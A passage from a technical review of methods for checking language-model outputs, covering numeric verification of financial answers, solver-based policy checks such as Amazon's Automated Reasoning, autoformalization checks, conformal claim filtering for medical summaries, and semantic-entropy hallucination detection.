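|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 10 | 0 | 167 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 456 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 2 | 0 | 87 |
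| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

VeriFin looks best on the answers from Qwen3-30B. It accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than the LLM judge, which accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones. Two published claim-checking systems, FinDVer and VerifierFC, accepted 34 and 27 of the wrong answers, respectively.

The check was hardly worth running on GPT-5.5's answers to this set. At most three of the 600 were wrong, and VeriFin rejected 37 correct ones. It looks more useful on the other question sets. On FinanceBench, the published percentages imply that the LLM judge accepted 66 of GPT-5.5's 67 answers, including nine of the ten wrong ones. VeriFin accepted 34, all correct, so an analyst would have to check the rest, almost half the answers, by hand. It abstained on 20 questions and rejected six correct answers.

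In the first row of the table, VeriFin rejected two-thirds of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers but only 6% of GPT-5.5's. This is puzzling because VeriFin is supposed to work out the correct value without using the answer. Perhaps the smaller model rounded more often. Hall and colleagues mention that some rejections came from differences between the scoring and verification criteria, but they don't break these down by model.

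There are also reasons to discount the zeros. XBRLFiling's questions come from the same calculation lists that VeriFin uses to check answers. For TAT-DQA, the group kept only questions with matching XBRL data. FinanceBench is more independent, but 19 of the registry's 59 metric definitions are specific to it. Some counts are also small. VeriFin accepted only ten of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on FinanceBench, so the 95% interval for its precision there extends down to 69.2%.

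The false rejections show that this method can fail even when Z3 reasons correctly, because the constraints can be wrong. VeriFin checked one correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for fiscal 2026. In another case, it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and made a depreciation adjustment that didn't apply. If the answer model had used the same wrong year as the planning model, VeriFin would have accepted a wrong answer. Keeping the answer out of the plan makes such a match less likely, but both models work from the same question and may misinterpret it in the same way.

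### Claims that are not sums

VeriFin checks only numerical answers, whereas a paragraph about a company also contains dates, names, comparisons and references to regulations. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, sort claims into six types and send each type to a suitable check:

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Total revenue was $42.3 billion | Match the value to a table cell |
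| Temporal | Revenue declined in the third quarter | Compare the periods |
| Entity | Jane Smith is the CFO | Match the person to the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew by 15% | Redo the comparison |
| Regulatory | A reference to an SEC rule | Look the rule up |
| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

For computational claims, FinGround chooses from 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from table cells and allows a difference of 0.5%. For Apple's operating expenses, that is about 311 million dollars, some 600 times VeriFin's tolerance. FinGround would therefore accept the correct figure "62.2 billion" but also the incorrect figure "62,400 million". Neither tolerance suits every text, and a better rule might base the tolerance on the claim's precision, allowing 50 million for "62.2 billion" and half a million for "62,151 million".

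Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its detector, a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels, reached an F1 score of 91.4%. It scored 90.2% on computational claims, compared with 71.3% for SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from the same model to find inconsistencies.

FinGround caught only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the correct one. Errors of that size are common when an answer uses the wrong year. For example, Apple's cost of goods sold in 2024 was 4.8% below the 2025 figure. Hedged wording such as "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms, and figures that companies later restated caused another 31%.

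Long filings add to the problem. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts put 1,847 questions to FinGround and found 27 errors that it missed. Fifteen were calculated figures whose inputs weren't in the passages the search returned. PHANTOM, a 2025 benchmark by Ji, Seyler and colleagues, tests how well models detect hallucinated answers to questions about long financial documents. Guo and colleagues cite PHANTOM as evidence of how serious the problem is, but couldn't test FinGround on it because it doesn't label separate claims. VeriFin partly avoids the search problem because it can take a value from the filing's tagged data once it knows which item it needs.

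Another approach is to give the rules to the model before it writes. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) translated accounting and SEC rules into formal logic and put them in the instructions of an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent reached 94.7% factual correctness on FinanceBench-style questions, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. The rules may well reduce errors, but no solver checks whether the agent followed them, so there is no proof that any particular answer complies.

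### Turning written rules into logic

To check text against an insurance policy or an eligibility rule, someone first has to formalise the rule. Suppose a health plan has two rules:

1. The plan covers an operation if the patient has been insured for at least 12 months and the surgeon has prior approval.
2. The plan does not cover cosmetic surgery.

Let $m$ be the number of months insured, and let $a$, $c$ and $k$ stand for "the surgeon has approval", "the plan covers the operation" and "the operation is cosmetic". A simple formalisation is

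$$R_1:\ (m\ge 12\ \wedge\ a)\rightarrow c,\qquad R_2:\ k\rightarrow\neg c.$$

A chatbot tells a patient, "You have been insured for 18 months and your surgeon has approval, so the plan covers your operation." The facts are $m=18$ and $a$, and the conclusion is $c$. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion is false. It finds none, so the conclusion follows from them.

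VeriFin needs only to ask whether the answer can be right. All of Apple's figures are fixed, so an answer that can be right must be right, to within the tolerance. Rules leave more open, and the solver has to distinguish more cases:

| Facts in the chatbot's text | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, approval | Covered | Valid: it must be true |
| 18 months, approval | Not covered | Invalid: it can't be true |
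| 18 months | Covered | Satisfiable: it depends on the approval |
| 18 months, approval, cosmetic surgery | Not covered | Impossible: the facts contradict the rules |

The last result looks absurd because people do have cosmetic surgery after 18 months of insurance. Any human reader takes the second rule as an exception to the first, but the formalisation omits this exception. The solver can therefore even infer from 18 months of insurance and an approval that an operation isn't cosmetic.

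The fix is to add "and the operation is not cosmetic" to the conditions of the first rule. The first text in the table is then no longer valid, only satisfiable, which is correct because the chatbot didn't mention whether the operation was cosmetic. So the more exceptions a policy has, the more a chatbot must spell out before a solver can approve its answer.

Solvers are most useful when rules interact in ways that people and language models overlook. An, Bayless and colleagues, the researchers behind Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, give an example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A park charges 50 dollars, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount incurs a 10-dollar fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10%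 tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A chatbot wrongly tells a senior with 35.40 dollars that this isn't enough to visit in the low season. The visit costs 35.75 dollars without credits, but only 35.34 dollars with 15 dollars of credits. Using credits reduces the discount and raises the price to 38.125 dollars, but the senior pays only 9 dollars for the credits, plus the remaining 23.125 dollars in cash and the tax. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both in reasoning mode, judged the chatbot's answer to be valid.

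### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock Guardrails, its set of safeguards for AI applications. A customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and if-then rules. Experts can inspect, test and correct the rules. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks the result against the rules. By default, the research version gives a verdict only if all three of its translations agree in meaning.

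Translation accuracy depends heavily on how the customer describes the variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of an employee who has worked somewhere for "2 years" and asks about parental leave. If the variable's description is just "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert two years to 24 months. According to the same page, translation may contain errors, but validation is mathematically sound if the translation is right.

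AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. The 99% in the research paper is not the share of correct answers that the service recognises, though a buyer might read the advertised figure that way.

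The first version of that paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reports that the system, called ARc, "exceeds 99% soundness". An and colleagues define soundness in the later version as

$$\text{soundness}=1-\frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}.$$

The researchers tested ARc three times on each of 563 answers to questions about 59 policy documents, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The questions came from ConditionalQA, a dataset in which answers hold only under stated conditions. The researchers created most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing a conclusion. About a third of the answers were not valid. The rules were generated automatically, and nobody had corrected them.

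| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations that agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
| Three LLM judges that agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) |

ARc approved only about one in seven correct answers. Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right, whereas approving every answer would have been right 67% of the time.

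A checker that approves nothing would have a soundness of 100%. Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If only 1 in 100 were wrong, a checker that approved everything would score 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness by abstaining, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval.

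That makes sense for the company that runs the chatbot, but someone who has just read an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals are wrong. The share is 5.6% for ARc and 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small difference that, with only ten wrong approvals, may be due to chance. Sonnet also approved almost four times as many correct answers.

In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, correcting the rules by hand raised the share of correct answers that ARc approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none in a test of 62 statements. The correction took several person-hours, and about two-thirds of the tests were not held out from the correction process. An and colleagues also had a language model revise rejected answers using ARc's feedback. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that ARc classified as valid rose from 9% to 46% after three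 rounds. Because the model revised the answers to satisfy ARc, this rise is not independent evidence that they became more accurate.

An and colleagues point out that the test also can't show how ARc handles mistakes language models make by themselves, because most of the wrong answers were mechanical alterations of correct ones.

### Checking the translation itself

Comparing several translations catches random errors but can miss one that all the models share. Another test is to translate the formula back into English, formalise that English again and use a solver to compare the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on Texas's transport code and its parks and wildlife code. This test can also miss an error if a model keeps the same mistake in both directions.

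Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid asking a second language model. Their system analyses each English sentence with a hand-written grammar and derives the possible logical readings by fixed rules. "Every student read a book", for example, may mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula $\varphi$ is equivalent to one of the readings $\psi$, by searching for a case in which

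$$\neg(\varphi\leftrightarrow\psi)$$

is true. If there is no such case, the two formulas always agree and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects a well-formed translation only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches. Otherwise it abstains.

Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 3,000 translations that three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) produced from sentences designed to be hard. Its verdicts matched the reference labels 99.7% of the time, while language models of the same size did far worse as judges. In a related test with 1,000 correct formulas and 1,000 with a single planted error, FOL-Proof made no mistakes. The best LLM judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones.

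The ten false accepts among the 3,000 translations all came from ambiguity. In five of them, FOL-Proof accepted a translation meaning "No A is P" for a sentence of the form "Some A is not P". The grammar allows that reading, but hardly anyone would intend it. An insurance policy that states "All pre-existing conditions are not covered" could similarly mean that the insurer covers none of them or that it doesn't cover all of them. If the grammar allows both readings, FOL-Proof can certify either translation, and the policyholder's claim may depend on which reading the insurer meant.

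Certification also reduces the number of questions a program can answer. When Clark and Katz restricted a reasoning program to certified translations, every answer it gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in three benchmarks. A single uncertified premise was enough to prevent an answer. These benchmarks use short sentences in simple English, and each needed its own conventions for naming things and interpreting certain constructions. A real insurance policy has longer sentences, cross-references and defined terms, so the program would probably answer a much smaller share of questions about one.

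Disagreement between translations can be useful. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that repeatedly formalising the same requirements for medical-device software exposed hidden ambiguity. When An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's policy, they found that it offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who still took the flight qualify. The airline has to decide what it meant, because no translation can settle that.

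### What a verdict guarantees

Let $F$ be the encoded facts, $R$ the encoded rules and $C$ the encoded conclusion. If the solver works correctly and the facts don't contradict the rules, a verdict of "valid" guarantees that

$$F\wedge R\models C,$$

which means that $C$ is true in every case where $F$ and $R$ are. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original policy, to the person's real circumstances or to the sentence that the user finally reads. Each of those can differ from its encoded version.

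**Mistranslation.** Suppose the health plan requires "at least 12 months" of insurance, but the model writes $m>12$ instead of $m\ge 12$. The solver will give the wrong answer only for patients with exactly 12 months. Tests with typical patients, such as those with 11 or 18 months, won't reveal the error, so whoever checks the rules should test values exactly at each limit.

**Incomplete rules.** Ryanair's refund policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. When ARc automatically translated the policy into formal rules, it didn't connect the exception to the general rule, so it judged a correct answer about denied boarding to be impossible. ARc did identify the two clashing rules behind this false alarm. An exception that is missing altogether is more dangerous, because no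 contradiction reveals it and the solver may approve a wrong answer.

A policy can also leave out a relevant fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, so an application should show users that list along with the verdict.

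**Vague terms.** An insurer may cover a stolen bicycle only if the owner took "reasonable care". A formalisation can turn this into a true-or-false variable, but a language model then has to decide whether locking the bicycle to a wooden fence was reasonable. The solver's proof takes that decision as given, though it is the only one the owner and the insurer are likely to dispute. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports experiments in which formal logic brought large gains on policies with objective criteria but limited benefit on subjective ones, because language models made errors when they extracted the facts. For a term like "reasonable", a checker should abstain and show a person the relevant facts.

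In many systems, a language model also explains the solver's result to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) shows that the model can reverse a correct verdict, especially when its input also contains misleading text. Some answers state the solver's verdict correctly and then draw the opposite conclusion. The remedy is to have ordinary program code write the conclusion from the solver's output. A language model can still add an explanation, as long as it can't change the verdict.

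## Statistical guarantees from filtering claims

Conformal filtering scores each claim in a text and deletes those that fall below a cutoff, which is set using labelled examples. Its guarantee is weaker than a solver's, but it works on any text that a program can split into claims. A solver can check a claim only after someone has translated it into logic, and most sentences in a discharge summary can't be translated that way. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method from conformal prediction, an older statistical technique for bounding the error rate of any model's outputs.

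### Setting the threshold

A hospital that wants to filter discharge summaries needs a scorer, which gives higher numbers to claims more likely to be right. The scorer can be an entailment model, an LLM judge, or a count of how often a claim reappears when the language model writes the text again. The guarantee holds even with a poor scorer, but the filter then deletes more true claims.

The hospital also needs $n$ calibration texts in which people have labelled every claim as supported or unsupported by the record. One of them might contain these claims about the patient on warfarin:

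| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has an irregular heartbeat | 0.96 | Supported |
| The patient takes warfarin | 0.93 | Supported |
| The dose is 5 mg a day | 0.71 | Unsupported |
| The patient has not bled since 12 March | 0.64 | Supported |
| The patient lives alone | 0.40 | Unsupported |

The filter deletes claims that score at or below a threshold. For each text, a program finds the lowest threshold that leaves only supported claims, which is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim, 0.71 in this example. This threshold removes the outdated dose, but also the true claim about bleeding. A text with no unsupported claims gets the lowest possible threshold.

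The program then sorts the $n$ thresholds from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of filtered texts that the hospital will allow to contain an error, and the brackets mean rounding up. In every new text, the filter deletes all claims that score at or below the chosen threshold. (Mohri and Hashimoto's formula keeps a claim that scores exactly at the threshold, which could let through the very claim that set it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, use the strict version.)

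With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is $100\times 0.9=90$, so the filter uses the 90th smallest threshold. Suppose it is 0.82. A new summary also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it because nobody has labelled the summary. If that threshold is 0.82 or less, every claim that survives the filter is supported. Now imagine placing the new summary's threshold in line with the other 99. If the summary is the same kind of text, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. In general,

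$$P(\text{every surviving claim is supported})\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The assumption behind "equally likely" is called exchangeability. It means that the calibration texts and the new text are as likely to appear in one order as in any other. Texts drawn at random from the same wards, and written by the same model in the same format, satisfy it. If the hospital calibrates the filter on texts about heart patients and then uses it on texts about children, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

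### What a 90% guarantee allows

If the hospital filters 1,000 summaries at this setting, up to about 100 may still contain an error, and the method does not identify which ones.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 texts that the hospital could have labeled. If the texts are independent draws, the true rate varies around 90% from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Roughly 6% of hospitals that followed the procedure correctly would have errors in more than 150 summaries per 1,000. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that guarantees for the particular calibration set are more relevant in practice, and that conformal prediction is valuable when that set is large enough.

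The number of labelled texts also limits how strict the target can be. With 99 texts, the lowest error rate the filter can aim for is 1 in 100, and aiming for 1 in 1,000 would take 999 texts. At the pace of the clinicians who labelled VeriFact's test data, labelling each claim once in 99 summaries of 30 claims each would take about 120 hours.

Mohri and Hashimoto needed fewer texts because they were testing the method rather than deploying it. They labelled 50 GPT-4 answers by hand from each of three collections. Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claims from about 30% to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. On general-knowledge questions, it raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims with Google, so their labels concern truth. If a hospital labelled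 claims against the patient's record instead, the guarantee would be about factual consistency.

### Error rates per claim and per text

A vendor might advertise that 99% of the claims in its summaries are right, which sounds much better than a 90% guarantee. But suppose a summary has 50 claims, and each is right with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

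$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.605.$$

About 395 of 1,000 such summaries would contain at least one error. For 90% of the summaries to be fully right, each claim would have to be right with probability $0.9^{1/50}\approx 99.8\%$, which allows about one wrong claim in 475.

Real errors, like fabricated citations, probably cluster in some texts, which leaves more of the others free of errors. Without knowing how they cluster, one can infer from the 99% only that between 50% and 99% of the summaries have no errors.

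A doctor signs a whole summary, so a rate per text seems more useful. But a summary with one trivial error then counts the same as a summary with ten serious ones. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that only requires a chosen share of the surviving claims to be true, but found that it brought small gains.

An error rate per item makes more sense when a program fills a database and nobody reads the text as a whole. For items that language models extract from drug labels and radiology reports, *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) bounds the expected share of accepted items that are wrong. Its labels for the drug data come from GPT-5-mini, so errors by that model could distort the bound.

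### Rare diseases and other subgroups

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 summaries are about rare diseases. If 30 of these and 70 of the other 950 contain an error, the total is 100 and the filter has met its target. But the error rate for patients with rare diseases is 60%, and they may depend most on an accurate summary because their next doctor is unlikely to know the condition well.

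A language model that knows little about a disease could easily repeat the same wrong detail every time it writes the summary, so a scorer based on repetition would give that detail a high score. The threshold mostly reflects common conditions, for which repetition may be a much better sign of accuracy.

One remedy is to calibrate the filter separately for each group. According to *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, this takes at least $\lceil 1/\alpha\rceil-1$ labelled cases per group, which is 19 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 9 for $\alpha=0.1$. With only nine labelled texts, the filter has to use the highest of their thresholds, so one bad text can make it delete nearly every claim. A hospital that sees a disease twice a year would need more than four years to collect nine cases. No method can guarantee the error rate for every possible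 kind of patient without further assumptions.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the question, such as its topic, and give a guarantee for groups that the user specifies in advance. Their method can also lower the guaranteed level when a stricter one would delete too many claims. They train the scorer so that the filter keeps more of the true claims.

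A guarantee that varies from text to text is useful only if the reader sees its level. A doctor who assumes the usual 90% when the guaranteed level is lower will trust the summary too much. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tries to keep more text without lowering the level. It combines scores from several language models, sets thresholds by group, and reports retaining substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods.

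### Missing facts and deleted warnings

A filter can only delete. If the language model left the penicillin allergy out of the summary, no threshold will put it back.

The filter can also create an omission. Suppose the allergy appears once in a long record and the model mentions it in only two of five drafts. A scorer that counts repetitions would give the claim a low score, and the filter would delete a true warning. The summary would still satisfy the guarantee, as would an empty one, because the guarantee requires only that the remaining claims are supported.

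Deleting a claim can also make the remaining claims misleading or leave them unsupported. If the filter keeps "The team restarted warfarin at a lower dose" but deletes the claim that the patient bled on the old dose, the next doctor may see no reason not to raise the dose again. In a legal brief, removing a doubtful case would leave the sentence that relies on it without authority.

In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) improve a version of the filter that handles such dependencies. It maps which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. Earlier versions used hand-designed scorers, which removed up to 60% of true claims when the permitted error rate was below 10%. By training the scorer instead, Hittesdorf and colleagues retained up to 141% more claims on one set of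 maths problems and up to 61% more on a mixed set of questions. Their method stops the filter from keeping a step in a proof without the steps before it, but the filter can still remove a warning that no other claim depends on.

### Tests with supplied references

In RAG systems, the model writes from documents it is given, so it may make fewer errors and leave less for a filter to delete. Chen and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on short biographies, competition maths problems and questions that people had typed into a search engine. They gave the model a reference containing the information it needed, so failed searches did not affect their results. GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims and labelled them, and the group compared a sample of its labels with people's.

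The usual score for such a filter is the share of outputs without a false claim, which counts an empty output as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often at least one claim survived, and whether the surviving claims were enough to answer the question. At strict targets, outputs were often empty or uninformative, and every scorer they compared kept only a limited share of the true claims. Supplying good references improved the answers before filtering but didn't remove this problem.

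Their results on scorers are more encouraging. An entailment model with 184 million parameters, given the whole reference and one claim at a time, matched or beat language models that rated their own confidence in each claim. Larger language models weren't reliably better at scoring. Qwen3-0.6B did as well as Qwen3-32B, which is about 50 times its size. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several responses helped, but step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably improve scoring.

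Chen and colleagues report that the small entailment model needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. Their estimates for a single pass imply a factor of only about 29, so the higher figure probably includes the five responses that the language model generates for each claim.

The filter was much less reliable when the calibration texts differed from the new ones. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues set thresholds with Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers by smaller open models. The share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially at strict levels, and the drop was largest for maths. Some entailment scorers still met the target with one model, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they didn't meet it consistently with the others.

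In another experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote these distractors, and they used only those that the model judged it might have produced itself. As the share of distractors rose, the share of error-free outputs dropped sharply below the target. This happened because the false claims in the calibration texts had mostly scored low, while many distractors scored as high as true claims.

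Adding distractors to the calibration texts fixed this only when there were enough of them. With 25% distractors in the test answers and 10% in the calibration texts, the filter still fell far short of the target. With 25% in both, it came close, but many more outputs were empty. To be safe, a hospital would have to guess how bad the model's future errors will be, and a pessimistic guess would make the filter remove much of the text.

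### Changes in how the model runs

Even the same model and the same kind of text may not be enough. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its numbers with less precision to save memory. They also set its temperature, which controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. Either choice can shift the probabilities a scorer uses.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, October 2026) measured the effect in eight small language models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The study used tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, for which conformal prediction returns a set of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. Doula and Mühlhäuser combined three levels of precision with four temperatures and calibrated under each of the 12 resulting configurations.

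Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated sets of answers for MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same configuration. This fell to an average of 63.9% when they calibrated under the other 11 configurations, and to an average of 50.8% under the worst configuration for each model. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

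The loss was hard to predict. On one of the other three tasks, the average stayed within a few points of the target, and some combinations of model and task exceeded it. Changing either the temperature or the numerical precision alone could cause a large drop. The study doesn't cover claim filtering, so these percentages don't carry over to discharge summaries, but a filter that relies on a model's probabilities or on repeated drafts has the same weakness. A hospital that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider changes its precision.

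One remedy is to calibrate separately under every configuration that might occur and use the most cautious threshold. In the audit, this restored the target in nearly all cases but made the answer sets larger. The equivalent drawback for a claim filter would be that it deletes more claims.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for cases where the new questions cover a different subject from the calibration questions. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, and calibration questions that look more like the new ones get more weight in setting the threshold. The method was tested with 16 open models on 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage (the share of answer sets that contain the correct answer) often fell below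 the 90% target. The correction raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was worst, but it made the answer sets modestly larger.

The method needs a batch of new questions but no labels for them, which suits a hospital that opens a new ward. Its guarantee holds only up to an error term, which grows if the scores behave differently on the new subject. The tests so far cover only multiple-choice questions. The correction also wouldn't detect the problem in Doula and Mühlhäuser's audit. If the questions stay the same and only the model's settings change, the classifier finds no difference and leaves the weights almost unchanged. A hospital therefore has to record the exact model, precision and temperature used for calibration, and recalibrate when any of them changes.

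### Flagging sentences in medical summaries

In *CARE*, the most complete medical application, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave the text intact and use a conformal threshold to decide which sentences a doctor should review. They tested the method on summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote from five kinds of source, including consultations, radiology findings and the notes behind discharge summaries. GPT-5 labelled the calibration data, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini scored each sentence five times.

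The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. With 350 calibration texts, the program picks the threshold that raises the fewest flags while missing an unsupported sentence in at most 51 of the texts. On discharge summaries from a private collection, the system flagged about eight sentences per summary, or 23% of sentences. It caught 94.9% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported, but 12.8% of the summaries still contained at least one that it missed.

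Because CARE doesn't delete anything, it can also deal with omissions. A separate control highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary, and limits the average share of omissions that it fails to highlight. It met its 15% target on all five collections, but only by highlighting much of the source when records were long. For discharge summaries it highlighted about 236 of 359 source sentences, which saves the doctor little reading. For consultations it highlighted 15 of 52, which is more manageable. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) takes a more direct approach and builds the summary from source sentences, using a threshold meant to retain a chosen share of the important ones.

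CARE's guarantees hold on average, but not for each subgroup. They also cover only what GPT-5 labelled as an error. Bedi and colleagues had clinicians annotate 46 documents, and the system flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered hallucinated. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A hospital with enough money could calibrate on clinicians' labels from the start.

*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the labels used to judge reports can be badly wrong. Conformal methods in radiology often produce a set of candidate reports that should include at least one acceptable one. An automatic tool called CheXbert labels each candidate as acceptable or not by extracting its findings and comparing them with those in the original report. Missing a collapsed lung and inventing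 a minor bone change each count as one error.

Radiologists judged 970 generated reports on 97 X-ray studies against the images. CheXbert's scores showed no positive relationship with their judgments. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, which count as correct under CheXbert. Two methods were calibrated with CheXbert to produce sets with a 70% chance of including an acceptable report. By the radiologists' standard, one reached only 67% to 68%. The other reached 75% to 76%, but its sets contained almost all of the ten candidates, so a radiologist would still have had to find an acceptable one.

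None of these studies filtered court briefs or company filings. A law firm could use the same formula, but someone would have to check at least nine past briefs against the opinions they cite to aim for a 90% guarantee, and at least 99 to aim for 99%. Those briefs would also have to resemble the next one, which is doubtful when the firm takes on a new area of law.

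## Reading signals inside the model

A conformal filter needs a score for each claim, and some scorers compute it from the model that wrote the text. If a model gives a different dose each time someone asks, it is probably guessing. Its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, may also differ between recalled facts and invented details. Both signals can be used without a source, so they can help when a record is missing or takes too long to search.

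### Asking the same question ten times

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one run and incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next.

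The test samples several answers to one question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "2.5 mg a day" and "a daily dose of 2.5 mg" form one group. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

Suppose a hospital asks a model ten times what daily dose of warfarin a patient should take after discharge. Six answers give 2.5 mg, three give 5 mg and one gives 3 mg. With natural logarithms,

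$$H=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90\ \text{nats}.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ if all ten differed. The hospital could send any answer with entropy above a chosen threshold to a person.

A value of 0.90 doesn't show which dose is right, since six answers of 5 mg and three of 2.5 mg would give the same result. Consistent errors are a bigger problem. If the model relies on an outdated note every time and answers "5 mg" in all ten runs, there is a single group with $p=1$, and $H=-1\ln 1=0$, the same value that ten correct answers would give.

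Farquhar's group tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For longer text, the group split biographies that GPT-4 had written into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

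The grouping step can also fail. In one test, it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998", which raised the entropy even though the answers didn't conflict. A clinical system could separate "2.5 mg" from "2.5 mg in the evening", because the first doesn't entail the second.

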